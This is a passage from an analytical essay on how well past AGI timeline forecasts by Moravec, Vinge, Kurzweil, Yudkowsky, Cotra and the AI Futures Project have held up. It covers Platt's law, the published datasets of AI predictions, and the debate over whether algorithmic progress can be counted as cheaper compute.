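Moravec's own recollections also count against 2010. In the early 1970s he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for one, and he guessed it would take about twenty years with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the time he planned the book, Moravec wrote, "even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely". In 1998, when the fastest machines cost tens of millions of dollars, he explained that nobody would use one to imitate a single person when millions of real people were available. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense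 only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

His 2004 account matches page 68 and how people at the time understood him, although people tend to make their old opinions sound neater in hindsight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where most participants shared Moravec's view that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's hardware.

Moravec's 2010 date was for an expensive computer that he didn't expect anyone to use for AI, so the absence of AGI in 2010 doesn't show that he was wrong. He did get a nearer prediction badly wrong. In the same book, as a reader points out in a review, he expected a general-purpose household robot within ten years.

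His dates also kept moving later. In 1976 he thought researchers could close the gap with the brain in ten years if they were willing to buy the hardware. In 1988 he put human equivalence at 2028, and in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) he put it at 2040, with machines surpassing people by 2050. Between 1976 and 1999, his date moved more than fifty years later. Anyone who credits the method with the 2028 forecast has to explain why it should be judged by that one and not the others. Moravec could fairly reply that the early dates assumed funding that never came. He wrote that the power available to a typical AI program hardly rose above a million instructions per second between 1960 and 1990, because the field bought more and cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

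### Why cheap hardware was supposed to bring AI

Moravec's 1998 paper argues for the step that the character Eliezer calls a "massive non-sequitur leap", from the brain's computing power to strong AI on a computer of equal power. Moravec listed what robots could see at each level of computing power. With a million instructions per second a program could follow a white line, with 100 million it could follow a road, and with a billion it could roughly perceive three-dimensional space. Programs that read printed text had also improved as computers got faster, and had come to rely more on learning from examples and less on handwritten rules. He inferred that AI improves about as fast as its researchers' computers do, and that it had seemed to stand still for thirty years because those computers had not become faster.

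The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen his evidence from fields such as vision, speech and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computation. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers wouldn't help much with those problems. Moravec said the researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most of human intelligence was unconscious and needed both enormous computing power and enormous amounts of knowledge.

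Hanson pressed Moravec on whether that knowledge would arrive as fast as the hardware, and Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a workstation starts at 100 million instructions per second and AI needs 10^14, a million times more. The price of computation halves every year, so a thousand researchers with a workstation each have enough computing power in year 20. If their employer fires seven eighths of them and spends the savings on computers for the rest, the hardware is ready in year 17, but AI arrives then only if the remaining 125 can make all the discoveries the thousand would have made. With ten researchers the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few could do enough trial and error.

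Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and how fast researchers with given computers could run them. Yudkowsky made essentially the same complaint in 2021, that nobody can date AGI without knowing how much people still have to learn. Moravec's only figure for the amount of learning came from biology. He estimated that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments. He thought engineers had already covered much of the same ground, but had no estimate of how many experiments they would need for the rest.

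In Yudkowsky's dialogue, "OpenPhil" accuses Moravec of overlooking the computation needed for training, a criticism that doesn't fit his later work. Eliezer defends him by saying that nobody in 1988 could have known AI would depend on enormous training runs, but by 1998 Moravec was describing something quite similar. Big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples, and the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot.

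Moravec didn't work out how much computation this would take, but his numbers are enough to calculate it. If the robot's computer matches the brain at 10^14 instructions per second, the factory's does 10^17, and in a year of training it performs about 3 × 10^24. That is about three times what a brain does by age 32, the figure Cotra multiplies by 1,000 in her lifetime anchor. Moravec's version would therefore have been near the bottom of her range, far below her estimates for training brain-sized networks, to which she gives most of her probability.

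### Vinge, Kurzweil and two forecasts of Yudkowsky's own

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew the joke that AI enthusiasts always say this, so he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge based his forecast mostly on the steady improvement of hardware and did not calculate the brain's computing power himself. He thought the software would take many false starts and would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

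Vinge still found the range reasonable in notes he added to the essay in 2003, which appear in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He thought the strongest argument against it was that people might never learn to organise so much hardware into a mind. He half-seriously proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If so, going from a thousand times today's computing power to a million times would improve software only as much as going from today's power to a thousand times that.

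Yudkowsky criticizes Vinge less than the others. He calls Vinge's range "more serious and sensible" than the headline estimate of thirty years, and in 2021 he thought it was too early to judge the range.

In 2001, as Yudkowsky reports it, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match the brain in 2023. He estimated that this would take 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. In 2023 a gaming graphics card that cost about $1,600 could perform roughly 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought a few hundred times less computing power than Kurzweil expected. He had extrapolated a trend of accelerating progress, and his high estimate for the brain required that trend to last longer than a lower estimate would have.

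Like Moravec, Kurzweil forecast the hardware and the AI separately. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Kurzweil expected the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms civilisation, in about 2045, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*.

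At the talk around 2004, Yudkowsky mainly objected to what Kurzweil predicted for the years after AI arrives. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue on the same schedule into the 2050s. Yudkowsky asked why it wouldn't speed up once machines that think thousands of times faster than people were designing the chips, and Kurzweil answered that their research was what would keep the law on schedule. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one to Kurzweil's forecasts for 2049 and 2059, but it has no bearing on whether human-level AI would arrive in 2029.

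In 1999 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that the most realistic estimate for "seed AI transcendence" was 2020, meaning the point when an AI that improves itself far exceeds human ability. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He reluctantly included this in the 2021 post after Luke Muehlhauser suggested that he should acknowledge it, and he counts it among the failures of the same trick. He gives his younger self credit for naming a year and being "plainly and simply wrong". A wide distribution around the same date would have spared him the embarrassment, but he might not have noticed the mistake.

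The estimate from about 2006 that the whole of evolution took about 10^43 operations can't be scored because it didn't include a year for AGI. Under Cotra's assumptions, nobody could afford a training run that large until the 2090s, but a reader in 2006 would have had to come up with those assumptions on their own.

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Forecaster | Year made | Quantity matched | Date given | Years ahead | Outcome |
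|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1976 | A million of the AI laboratories' computers | About 1986, if funded | 10 | Nobody funded it |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Up to 22 | Right, and several years early |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human equivalence, with 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | 2028 | 40 | Hardware early, AI date not yet due |
| Vinge | 1993 | Hardware trend, with no brain figure of his own | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 | Still open |
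| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 for about $1,000 | Before 2030 | Up to 32 | Nearly met by 2023 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | One brain's computation, by his later account | 2020 | 21 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level machines | 2040 | 41 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | 2023 | 22 | Hundreds of times short |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | 27 | Not yet due |
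| Unnamed | About 2006 | 10^43 operations, all of evolution | None | None | Can't be scored |

Of the forecasters Yudkowsky discusses in his 2021 post, only he had given a date for AI that had already passed by then. If one accepts his reading of Moravec, Moravec had too.

### Better than what?

AGI did not exist in 2021, so no method of forecasting its arrival had yet succeeded. Christiano therefore wrote in the comments that anyone who says a method hasn't worked should compare it with another method that was available at the time. His impression was that forecasts resembling Bio Anchors had done fairly well by comparison, though he said evidence about the other methods could easily change his mind. Without such evidence, he thought the post's title was misleading, even if its arguments were sound.

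Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this asked too much. He said that good forecasters often can't describe everything they do, and that people can learn from a criticism that doesn't include a complete replacement. Christiano agreed that a critic doesn't have to be able to spell out a better method. But he still thought "never works" was an overstatement unless Yudkowsky showed whether the method had worked, and he considered Moravec's view more reasonable in hindsight than the view Yudkowsky held ten years later.

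In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky compared Moravec's forecast with the common intuition that AI was nowhere close. He found the forecast impressive for a guess made decades ahead about a technology that nobody had a plan for building. He took Moravec's date to be 2010 to 2020, so the forecast he defended was worse than the one in the book. He added that Yudkowsky, who seemed to expect AGI sooner than Karnofsky did, had even more reason to be impressed.

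The old papers contain some of the rival views Christiano asked about. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent" machine before the end of the twentieth century. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which implies no date. In 1998 Moravec reported that many long-standing AI researchers scoffed at his dates and thought a few centuries more believable.

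If AGI arrives in 2030, Moravec's forecast of 2028 will have been two years early, Good's thirty years early, and a forecast of two centuries from 1998 more than 160 years late. If it arrives in 2060, Moravec's will have been 32 years early and the two-century forecast well over a century late. Moravec's is the closest of the three in both cases. But this comparison covers very few forecasts, and most of what we know about his opponents' dates comes from Moravec, who had good reason to mention the least plausible ones.

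### Near the mark by luck

Yudkowsky answers that an accurate date doesn't show that the argument behind it was sound. In his dialogue, the character Eliezer tells Moravec in 1988 that strong AI could arrive around 2010 even though Moravec's reasoning is "completely broken". When Humbali, another character, suggests a much wider range, Eliezer says it would be more likely to contain the right answer by coincidence, and less amusing if it did.

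An accurate forecast is weaker evidence for the method behind it if the forecaster could easily have been right by chance. If a sound method gets within ten years of the truth half the time, and a year picked at random from the coming century gets that close about one time in five, then a forecast that close multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 2.5. Someone who had given Moravec's method a 20% chance of being sound should raise that to about 38%, and someone who had given it 2% should go to about 5%. Karnofsky, who thought a good result should cause a "noticeable update", and Yudkowsky, who thought the method hopeless, could therefore see the same success and still disagree. An accurate forecast is even weaker evidence if forecasters tend to say "a few decades" whatever their method, because some of them will then be right whenever AGI comes.

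The details of Moravec's forecast test it better than the date does. He expected machines to match people around when $1,000 bought 10^13 operations per second. $1,000 bought that much by about 2020, but no program made a $1,000 computer the equal of a person. If AGI arrives in 2028, he will have been right about the year because two errors cancelled. Hardware got cheaper faster than he expected, and intelligence took more hardware, or more knowledge, than he had allowed for. His later estimate of 10^14 fits somewhat better, because $1,000 bought about half of that in 2023, but he paired it with a date of 2040.

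A ten-year error is still small for a forecast made forty years ahead. That accuracy supports the weaker claim that AI would advance when computation became cheap, but not the claim that human-level AI arrives when computers match the brain's computing power.

Yudkowsky also thought that anyone with a model good enough to predict when AGI will arrive should be able to make bold predictions about the years before it. Moravec made some. He extended a graph to predict when supercomputers and cheap computers would reach 10^13 operations per second, and he was right about both. He was wrong about the household robot, which depended on someone working out how to program it.

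## Whether forecasts always land about thirty years ahead

Yudkowsky was also suspicious that AI forecasts tended to land about thirty years ahead. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Eliezer is too tired to read Cotra's report closely, so he asks whether it puts AGI about thirty years away. "OpenPhil" replies that the median is 2050. Eliezer then cites Platt's law, the half-joking rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. If forecasters arrive at thirty years whatever they calculate, their calculations probably don't determine the answer.

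### What Platt said

Yudkowsky took the law from a lecture in which Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge added Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had already been saying such things for thirty years. In a later reprint, Vinge cites a private communication as his source, so readers can't look up Platt's own words.

Vinge reported a remark that people had been making such claims for thirty years, whereas in Yudkowsky's version each forecast puts AI thirty years ahead. A forecast in 1965 that AI was twenty years away and another in 1985 that it was ten years away would both fit the remark Vinge reported but break Yudkowsky's law.

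Vinge took the remark as a warning about vague wording, since the deadline in "within thirty years" moves every time somebody repeats the phrase. He therefore named the years 2005 and 2030, a range whose midpoint was about 25 years away. Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge put thirty years in his abstract as a joke at his own expense, because his audience had often heard that strong AI was thirty years away and would now hear the same about superintelligence. But Yudkowsky adds that only Vinge could confirm this.

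### The collected forecasts

Yudkowsky's institute commissioned two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature for predictions about AI, and 95 of those they found implied a date. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, later removed duplicates, survey averages and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, which left 65. For each one, it recorded the first year in which the forecast implied that human-level AI would more likely than not exist.

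At first, the results in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* seem to support Platt's law. The median forecast was thirty years ahead. The correlation between the year of a forecast and its distance was only 0.13, so later forecasters gave about the same distance as earlier ones. If they had all predicted the same date, the distance would have shrunk by a year every year, and the correlation would have been −1.

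However, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the gap between forecast and predicted date to change. The few old ones don't fit the law well. All six from before 1980 were less than thirty years ahead, which is about as likely as six heads in a row, or 1.6%. These six are the closest in the dataset to the claims Platt had in mind.

Matthew Barnett posted one of AI Impacts' graphs under Yudkowsky's article and called the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a rule that was half a joke. Another commenter thought the data were good enough to use only from 1994 onwards, and saw a median of about 35 years. Karnofsky disagreed with Barnett in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought a trend line through the points wouldn't run close to thirty years and would put a 2020 forecast further out than that.

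Barnett then fitted the line and agreed that it put a 2020 forecast more than thirty years ahead. But the usual method minimises the squared errors, so a few extreme guesses can shift the line a lot, and one person in the collection had predicted AI in the year 3012. Barnett therefore dropped every forecast of a date after 2100. The new line was closer to the law, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

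Barnett admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary, and it also distorts the trend. A forecast made in 1960 could look 140 years ahead and stay in the data, but one made in 2010 could look only 90 years ahead. The cut-off therefore removes more of the long forecasts from recent years, which lowers the recent end of the trend line. Extreme guesses hardly affect a median, so the median of thirty years that AI Impacts found without the cut-off is a better summary.

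Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had already analysed the original 95 forecasts. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the one the forecaster named or the middle of a range. He and Sotala then tested two popular theories. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate named a date within five years of their expected death. The forecasts better fit the second theory, that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts.

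Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used seems to have recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so Moravec, Kurzweil and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and counted again.

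| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years, except among people outside these fields, but nearly two thirds of the forecasts fell outside that range. The median is thirty years, which is also outside it, because a long tail of much later forecasts balances the many forecasts of about twenty years. Platt's law is therefore roughly right about the median of these widely scattered forecasts, but it doesn't hold for "any forecast".

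Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 forecasts that had already failed had put AI about as many years ahead as the rest, and suspected that newer forecasters were making the same errors. Fifteen cases are too few to show much. But they also argued, as Yudkowsky would nine years later, that forecasters who reason from Moore's law to AI need to show that no new insights are necessary, and often don't.

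The pattern may come partly from who chooses to make a forecast public. AI Impacts compared public forecasts with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. People tend to announce opinions they find exciting, and a forecast of AI centuries from now is less exciting than one of AI soon. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* adds that recent surveys fairly reliably put AI between 2040 and 2050, while the median of the individual forecasts was in the 2030s.

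### What a constant distance would mean

Even if every forecaster had said thirty years, they wouldn't necessarily have been wrong. Suppose somebody thinks AGI has the same 2.3% chance of arriving every year. On her view, there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within thirty years, so her median is thirty years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, her median is still thirty years away. She would have said 2018 in 1988, and she would say 2056 in 2026.

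Her forecasts would follow Platt's law exactly, and events so far would give her little reason to change her mind. The probability of no AGI in the 38 years from 1988 to 2026 is

0.5^(38/30) ≈ 0.42.

If she isn't sure what the yearly chance is, her median should even move further away as years pass without AGI. Suppose she thinks 10% and 1% are equally likely, which gives a median of about 17 years. After twenty years without AGI, she should think there is only a 13% chance that 10% is right, and her median will be about 55 years away. Progress in AI should have moved it closer again. These two effects could cancel out and keep the forecast at thirty years, though it would be a coincidence if they did so for decades.

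Yudkowsky was angry mainly because the predicted distance to AGI hadn't shrunk. He complained that thirty years still sounded reasonable in 2020, "while the air is filling up with AI smoke". Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI doesn't answer his complaint, because anyone who had noticed AI improving quickly should have raised that chance.

If the compute requirement is fixed and the hardware trend is steady, a brain-compute forecast gives the same date whatever year it is made. A forecaster who still says thirty years a decade later must have changed one of her inputs. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, she must have raised the requirement a hundredfold or decided that computers will improve more slowly. She may have good reasons for the change, but the original date was less certain than the calculation suggested.

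The estimated computing requirement did rise from one forecaster to the next. Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 2,000 times the one in Moravec's 1988 book, and Cotra, who also counted training, raised the requirement by many more orders of magnitude. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, each new forecaster thinks the last one simply picked the wrong biological quantity. Counting training was a real improvement, but forecasts still put AGI decades away even as computers became millions of times faster, because forecasters kept concluding that it needed more computation.

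### Who kept their dates

Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test. Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling it one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions. It was 27 years away when he bet on it in 2002 and is three years away now. Vinge also kept his forecast range.

In 1988 Moravec predicted that machines would match people by 2028, and in 1999 he predicted 2040. This is the pattern Platt's law describes, but with a gap of about forty years instead of thirty. His date for a $1,000 computer that matches the brain, however, stayed at about 2030, although he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. He could calculate that date, but the date for machines that match people depended on his judgement of how long the remaining work would take.

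Two years after her report, Cotra moved her median forecast for AGI earlier, from about 2050 to about 2040, so it went from about thirty years away to about eighteen.

In surveys of researchers, too, the predicted date stayed nearly the same for a while, even as it got closer. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, 738 machine-learning researchers answered a 2022 survey about when machines would reach a high level of general ability. Their median answer was about 2059, 37 years away. In a similar survey in 2016, the median had been about 45 years away. In the next survey, in 2023, the median was 2047.

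### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and they have revised their forecasts often enough to test whether the law holds for individuals. The figures below come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Where they gave only a year, the distance is measured to the middle of that year.

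| Forecast made | Forecaster | Median for AGI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2050 | 30 |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | 10 |
| 2021 | Lifland | 2060 | 39 |
| July 2022 | Lifland | 2050 | 28 |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | 4.5 |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | 14.5 |
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2.5 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | 6 |
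| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | End of 2030 | 5 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Start of 2035 | 9 |

The two earliest medians are rough reconstructions from the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040. His November 2020 forecast was for the "point of no return", which may not come in the same year as AGI.

Neither of them stayed at thirty years for long. Kokotajlo's date then held at 2027 for more than two years, so the time remaining shrank, which should never happen under Platt's law. But in 2025 his date slipped by more than three years. The first slip, in February, came mainly from a forecasting argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, and in November he said things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

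The dates came forward again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts slightly.

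On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would do better with this kind of AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028, a standard at least as demanding as AGI.

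These forecasts put AGI only about a year away. They come from some of the people who expect AGI soonest, so they don't show what a typical forecaster thinks. But even if they turn out to be wrong, they refute a law that "any AI forecast" lands about thirty years ahead.

Lifland and colleagues also didn't base their forecasts on the brain. Their most important evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Several of their methods extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

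Their more detailed model does estimate how much effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, developers will need to build an automated coder. But it bases this estimate on the performance of existing AI. At first they used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. By August they had added how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much money it earns. Nobody could have done this in 1988, when no AI was close enough to the goal to measure. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people can't say much about the timing of AGI until it is near.

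Even then, the timing surprised Kokotajlo and his co-authors. In August, he expected AGI sooner than any of them, but he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Less than three months later, they concluded that AI was speeding up progress by at least that much.

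Yudkowsky had instead predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biology-inspired estimate putting AGI thirty years away. He was thinking of the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, which people were saying would take fifty years when they were two years away. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the last two years before AGI have already begun, and the forecasters who get the most attention are saying that it is close. His prediction could still come true, since it requires only one person to publish a brain-based estimate with a late date. But that makes it a weak test of the method, because a single bad estimate is little evidence about the quality of the others.

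### Whether the law matters to the critique

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo wrote that whether Platt's law is true seemed to him a big point of disagreement. Adam Shimi replied that this was "as wrong as is physically possible". He thought none of Yudkowsky's arguments would need to change even if no forecaster had ever predicted AGI in thirty years.

Shimi backed this up from the text. The name "Platt" appears only six times in a post of about 20,000 words. When Eliezer wonders aloud which adjustable inputs let Cotra's model hit thirty years so exactly, "OpenPhil" replies only "Eliezer", which Shimi read as Yudkowsky admitting that the line was a quip. The character who spends the most time defending the thirty-year figure is Humbali, whom Yudkowsky invented to be wrong. Shimi also thought that judging a forecast by a surface resemblance would contradict everything else Yudkowsky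 had written about reasoning.

Kokotajlo had read the quip as an argument that if Cotra's inputs were loose enough to give almost any date, something else must have led her to 2050, most likely an unconscious preference for a date that sounded sensible. On this reading, the law is evidence of such a preference. There would be less reason to suspect one if most forecasters had said ten years or sixty.

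Shimi is right about the main argument. If nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, a brain-compute forecast is uninformative whether it gives ten years or a hundred. But Kokotajlo's reading also explains how a careful researcher could get a respectable date from an uninformative method. The sets of inputs Cotra considered reasonable put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from 2% to 45%. An unconscious preference for a respectable date could have influenced her choice among them, but the range isn't evidence that she had one.

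Karnofsky pointed out that the report didn't lead everybody to thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis and arrived at fifteen or less. He thought it would have been fairer to make the milder objection that Cotra's answer of "a few decades" is suspicious because forecasters have been saying that for so long. He replied that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades.

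The accuracy of a thirty-year forecast depends on when it was made. If AGI arrives in 2030, a thirty-year forecast made in 1990 was ten years too early, one made in 2000 was exactly right, and one made in 2010 was ten years too late. Cotra's, made in 2020, was twenty years too late.

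## Whether better algorithms can be counted as cheaper compute

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, which treats algorithmic progress like a steady fall in the price of chips. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong whatever rate she chose, and in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he tried to show why by applying her assumption to the past.

### Running the assumption backwards

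If the compute requirement halves every h years, somebody whose methods are t years out of date needs

2^(t / h)

times as much compute to get the same result. Yudkowsky tried this on three achievements. One was GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. It is a Transformer, a type of neural network that researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all later language models use, and he asked what it would take to match it with older types. He also asked what it would take to play professional-level Go, as DeepMind's program AlphaGo did by 2016, with the methods of 2006, and to match everything deep learning had achieved by 2021 with those same methods.

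| Achievement | Age of methods | Halving every 3 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 2 years | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with methods of 2017 | 2 years | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2 times | About 2 times |
| AlphaGo with methods of 2006 | 10 years | 10 times | 16 times | 32 times | 8 to 16 times |
| The best of 2021 with methods of 2006 | 15 years | 32 times | 64 times | 181 times | About 50 times |

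Yudkowsky's figures are a fair reading of Cotra's assumption, and he thought they were plainly wrong. In 2006 hardly anybody could train a neural network with many layers, because the signals that adjust its parameters faded or blew up as they passed through it. Researchers were just starting to publish a way around this. Yudkowsky illustrates what people did instead with the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models of about half a dozen types. A researcher today would ask why the team didn't use the same computation to train one bigger model. Yudkowsky's answer is that bigger networks didn't help much at the time, and nobody had a standard way to get better results from far more compute.

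If that's right, neither fifty nor five thousand times as much compute would have helped somebody build GPT-3 in 2006. Yudkowsky's objection to the assumption therefore still applies at a faster rate of algorithmic progress, such as the sixteen-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured on image recognition, which raises the factor from 50 to about 2,400.

### What Cotra meant by a year's requirement

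Cotra replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post by explaining what she meant by the compute requirement for a given year. She imagines a team of good researchers, about as many as built AlphaGo, starting work on the task that year. They have unlimited money, even more than exists in the world, to buy as much computation, data and low-skilled labour as they want at that year's prices. They have perhaps two to five years, and they come up with the cheapest plan they can. The requirement is the amount of computation in that plan.

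She called the definition convoluted and said it was the best she had managed after about ten hours of thought. She needed it because nobody can create a working program overnight, even with enough computers, but it still seems meaningful to say that a task needs less compute than it used to. On this definition, she thought a good team could have matched GPT-style models a couple of years earlier with "somewhat more compute", and AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more", though she wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

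Cotra's definition changes the backtest because it gives her imaginary researchers time to invent new methods, while Yudkowsky forbade his to use anything invented later. A team that started in 2017 would have finished between 2019 and 2022 and could have used the Transformer. The Go team would have had until 2011 at the latest to learn to train deep networks, a little before the rest of the field did, with unlimited computers to experiment on. It might have succeeded, but nobody can check.

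So Cotra's answer deals with the charge that her rate implies something ridiculous, but it makes her requirement depend on what clever people would discover in a few years if money were no object. That is close to what Yudkowsky said nobody knows. For 2020, she used the single giant training run of her big model path in place of this unknown.

Kokotajlo had expected her to defend the rate as an average, with the compute needed for some tasks falling much faster than for others. That would have been a weaker answer, because she was forecasting a single task, and a rate that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for one task.

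### How much of the progress came from hardware

Shulman defended the emphasis on compute in another way. He wrote that AI improves with more compute, more researchers, and more time for them to work. Compute helps directly, helps researchers run more experiments, and makes some algorithms worthwhile that are useless on small machines. Over the history of the field, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He thought a forecaster should use all three inputs but give compute "pride of place" because it has changed the most.

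Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't show that algorithms mattered little. The number of researchers determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are, so a field that keeps the same hundred researchers for thirty years still produces thirty years' worth of new algorithms.

Shulman agreed that the trend alone can't separate the effects of two inputs that rise together, but he thought other evidence could. People have run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Researchers have also studied what happened when chips stopped getting faster in the usual way, and when graphics chips became available for general computing. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware accounted for the larger share of progress, especially if that share includes gains from algorithms that nobody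 would have developed without the hardware.

Kosoy replied with cases that seemed to refute any such accounting. She asked whether, with any reasonable advantage in compute, alpha-beta pruning (the classic way of searching through chess moves) could match AlphaGo, or support vector machines (a popular learning method before deep learning) could match the best image recognition. She also asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that turned the user's words into questions, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

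### A range in which more compute helps

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, offered a model that accommodates both of them. In his model, each algorithm has a range of compute in which adding more helps, and beyond that range adding more does very little. At the small scales where an old algorithm still works well, a new one is only modestly better. He guessed that AlphaGo's methods might be worth about a factor of ten over alpha-beta pruning at those scales, though he said he didn't know. New algorithms use compute somewhat more efficiently, but they mainly extend the range, so that performance keeps rising with compute as it did before.

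The invented numbers below show how this affects a measurement of algorithmic progress. The new method gains more from each tenfold increase in compute, and the old one never scores above 75.

| Score wanted | FLOP with the old method | FLOP with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10^18 | 10^17 | 10 times |
| 60 | 10^20 | 10^18 | 100 times |
| 70 | 10^22 | 10^19 | 1,000 times |
| 80 | No amount is enough | 10^20 | No finite number |

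Comparing the two methods at a score of 50 correctly gives a tenfold reduction in compute, but that figure doesn't help estimate how much compute a score of 80 would require. Bio Anchors multiplies the 2020 compute requirement by a single factor that falls over time, which is exactly right only if the reduction is the same at every score.

According to Kosoy, Xu's model assumes that whenever more compute becomes available, somebody soon finds an algorithm that can use it, and that the best available algorithms together trace one smooth curve of performance against compute. She found this suspicious, since there is no obvious reason for very different algorithms to lie on one curve. She also thought the model gave no support to Cotra's main anchors, which extrapolate the behaviour of today's networks to networks the size of a brain. If today's methods stop improving before networks reach that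 size, their replacements may need a quite different amount of compute.

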